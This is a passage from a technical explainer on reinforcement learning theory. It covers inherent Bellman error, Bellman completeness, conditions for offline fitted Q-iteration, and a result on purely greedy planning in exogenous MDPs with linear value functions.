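In the hard examples, the features can represent Q*, but they may not be able to represent the intermediate functions that value iteration computes. Each time they cannot, the fit adds an error. The inherent Bellman error of a family of action-value functions measures how large this error can be. It is the largest distance between the exact Bellman update of any function in the family and the family member nearest to that update. When it is zero, the family is closed under the update, a property known as Bellman completeness.

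Linear MDPs have zero inherent Bellman error, because the expected next value of any function is linear in the features. If the inherent Bellman error is e in the supremum norm, then after enough iterations, fitted value iteration gives a greedy policy that loses at most 2e/(1 − γ)². This bound is linear in e, and in general no better dependence on e is possible.

The rover with Q* as its only feature does not have this property. The family consists of the multiples θQ*, with θ between 0 and 1. One update turns θQ* into

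θQ* + (1 − θ)r,

and the rewards r are not a multiple of Q*. The nearest multiple of Q* to r is off by 0.47, so this is the inherent Bellman error, and the bound on the loss is 95 out of a possible 10. Yet value iteration works perfectly. If each fit minimises the largest error, θ moves 1/19 of the remaining distance towards 1 in every round and converges to it. A small inherent Bellman error is thus sufficient for planning but not necessary.

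Closure is also more fragile than linearity of Q*, because adding features can destroy closure but can never make a linear Q* non-linear. For the rover that always earns 1, the constant feature is closed under the update. Suppose we add a second feature that is 1 for staying in the shade and 0 otherwise. If a function gives this state-action pair an extra value of 1, the update adds 0.9 to the values of both actions that lead to the shade, and the two features cannot represent the result. The error is now 0.45, although the optimal values are still constant.

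Learning from a fixed batch of data also tends to require some condition beyond a good approximation of Q*. Xie and Jiang compare three such conditions. Fitted Q-iteration requires closure. A second method allows the updated functions to lie in a larger helper family, which it uses to subtract the part of the squared error caused by randomness in the next state. A third method doesn't model the updated functions, but it requires a family that can express how often each candidate policy visits a state and action relative to the data.

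These conditions are hard to verify in a real problem. Steier writes that Bellman completeness is "rarely checkable in practice" and lists guarantees with testable assumptions as an open problem. The terms are also easy to confuse. In the same survey, Steier describes Jin and colleagues' result as holding under "linear realizability", which often means only that Q* is linear. Their proof relies on linear transitions, and the lower bounds above rule out a comparable guarantee when only the optimal values are linear.

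### Known dynamics with outside randomness

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a positive result for linear value functions when the agent knows everything about the problem except a random process it cannot influence. For example, a shop that orders stock knows how orders and sales change its inventory and profit, but not what customers will demand.

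Such an agent doesn't need to explore, because once it has seen a day's demand, it can work out what any other order would have earned. The algorithm estimates the demand process from past data, fits a linear value function to the state after each order and before the next demand, and always takes the action that looks best. The features must satisfy a closure condition, meaning that one round of planning turns linear values into approximately linear ones. The total loss then grows with the number of features, demand levels and steps, but not with the number of inventory levels or possible orders.

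The tabular version's total loss over N episodes is at most of order H²m√N, where H is the number of steps per episode and m is the number of demand levels. With 20 steps and ten levels, the bound on average loss per episode falls to a tenth of the maximum return after about 4 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In experiments on synthetic and resource-management problems, the greedy methods consistently did better than the alternatives. Liang and colleagues also prove that if the rewards or the effects of actions are unknown, an agent that never explores can keep losing the same amount in every episode.
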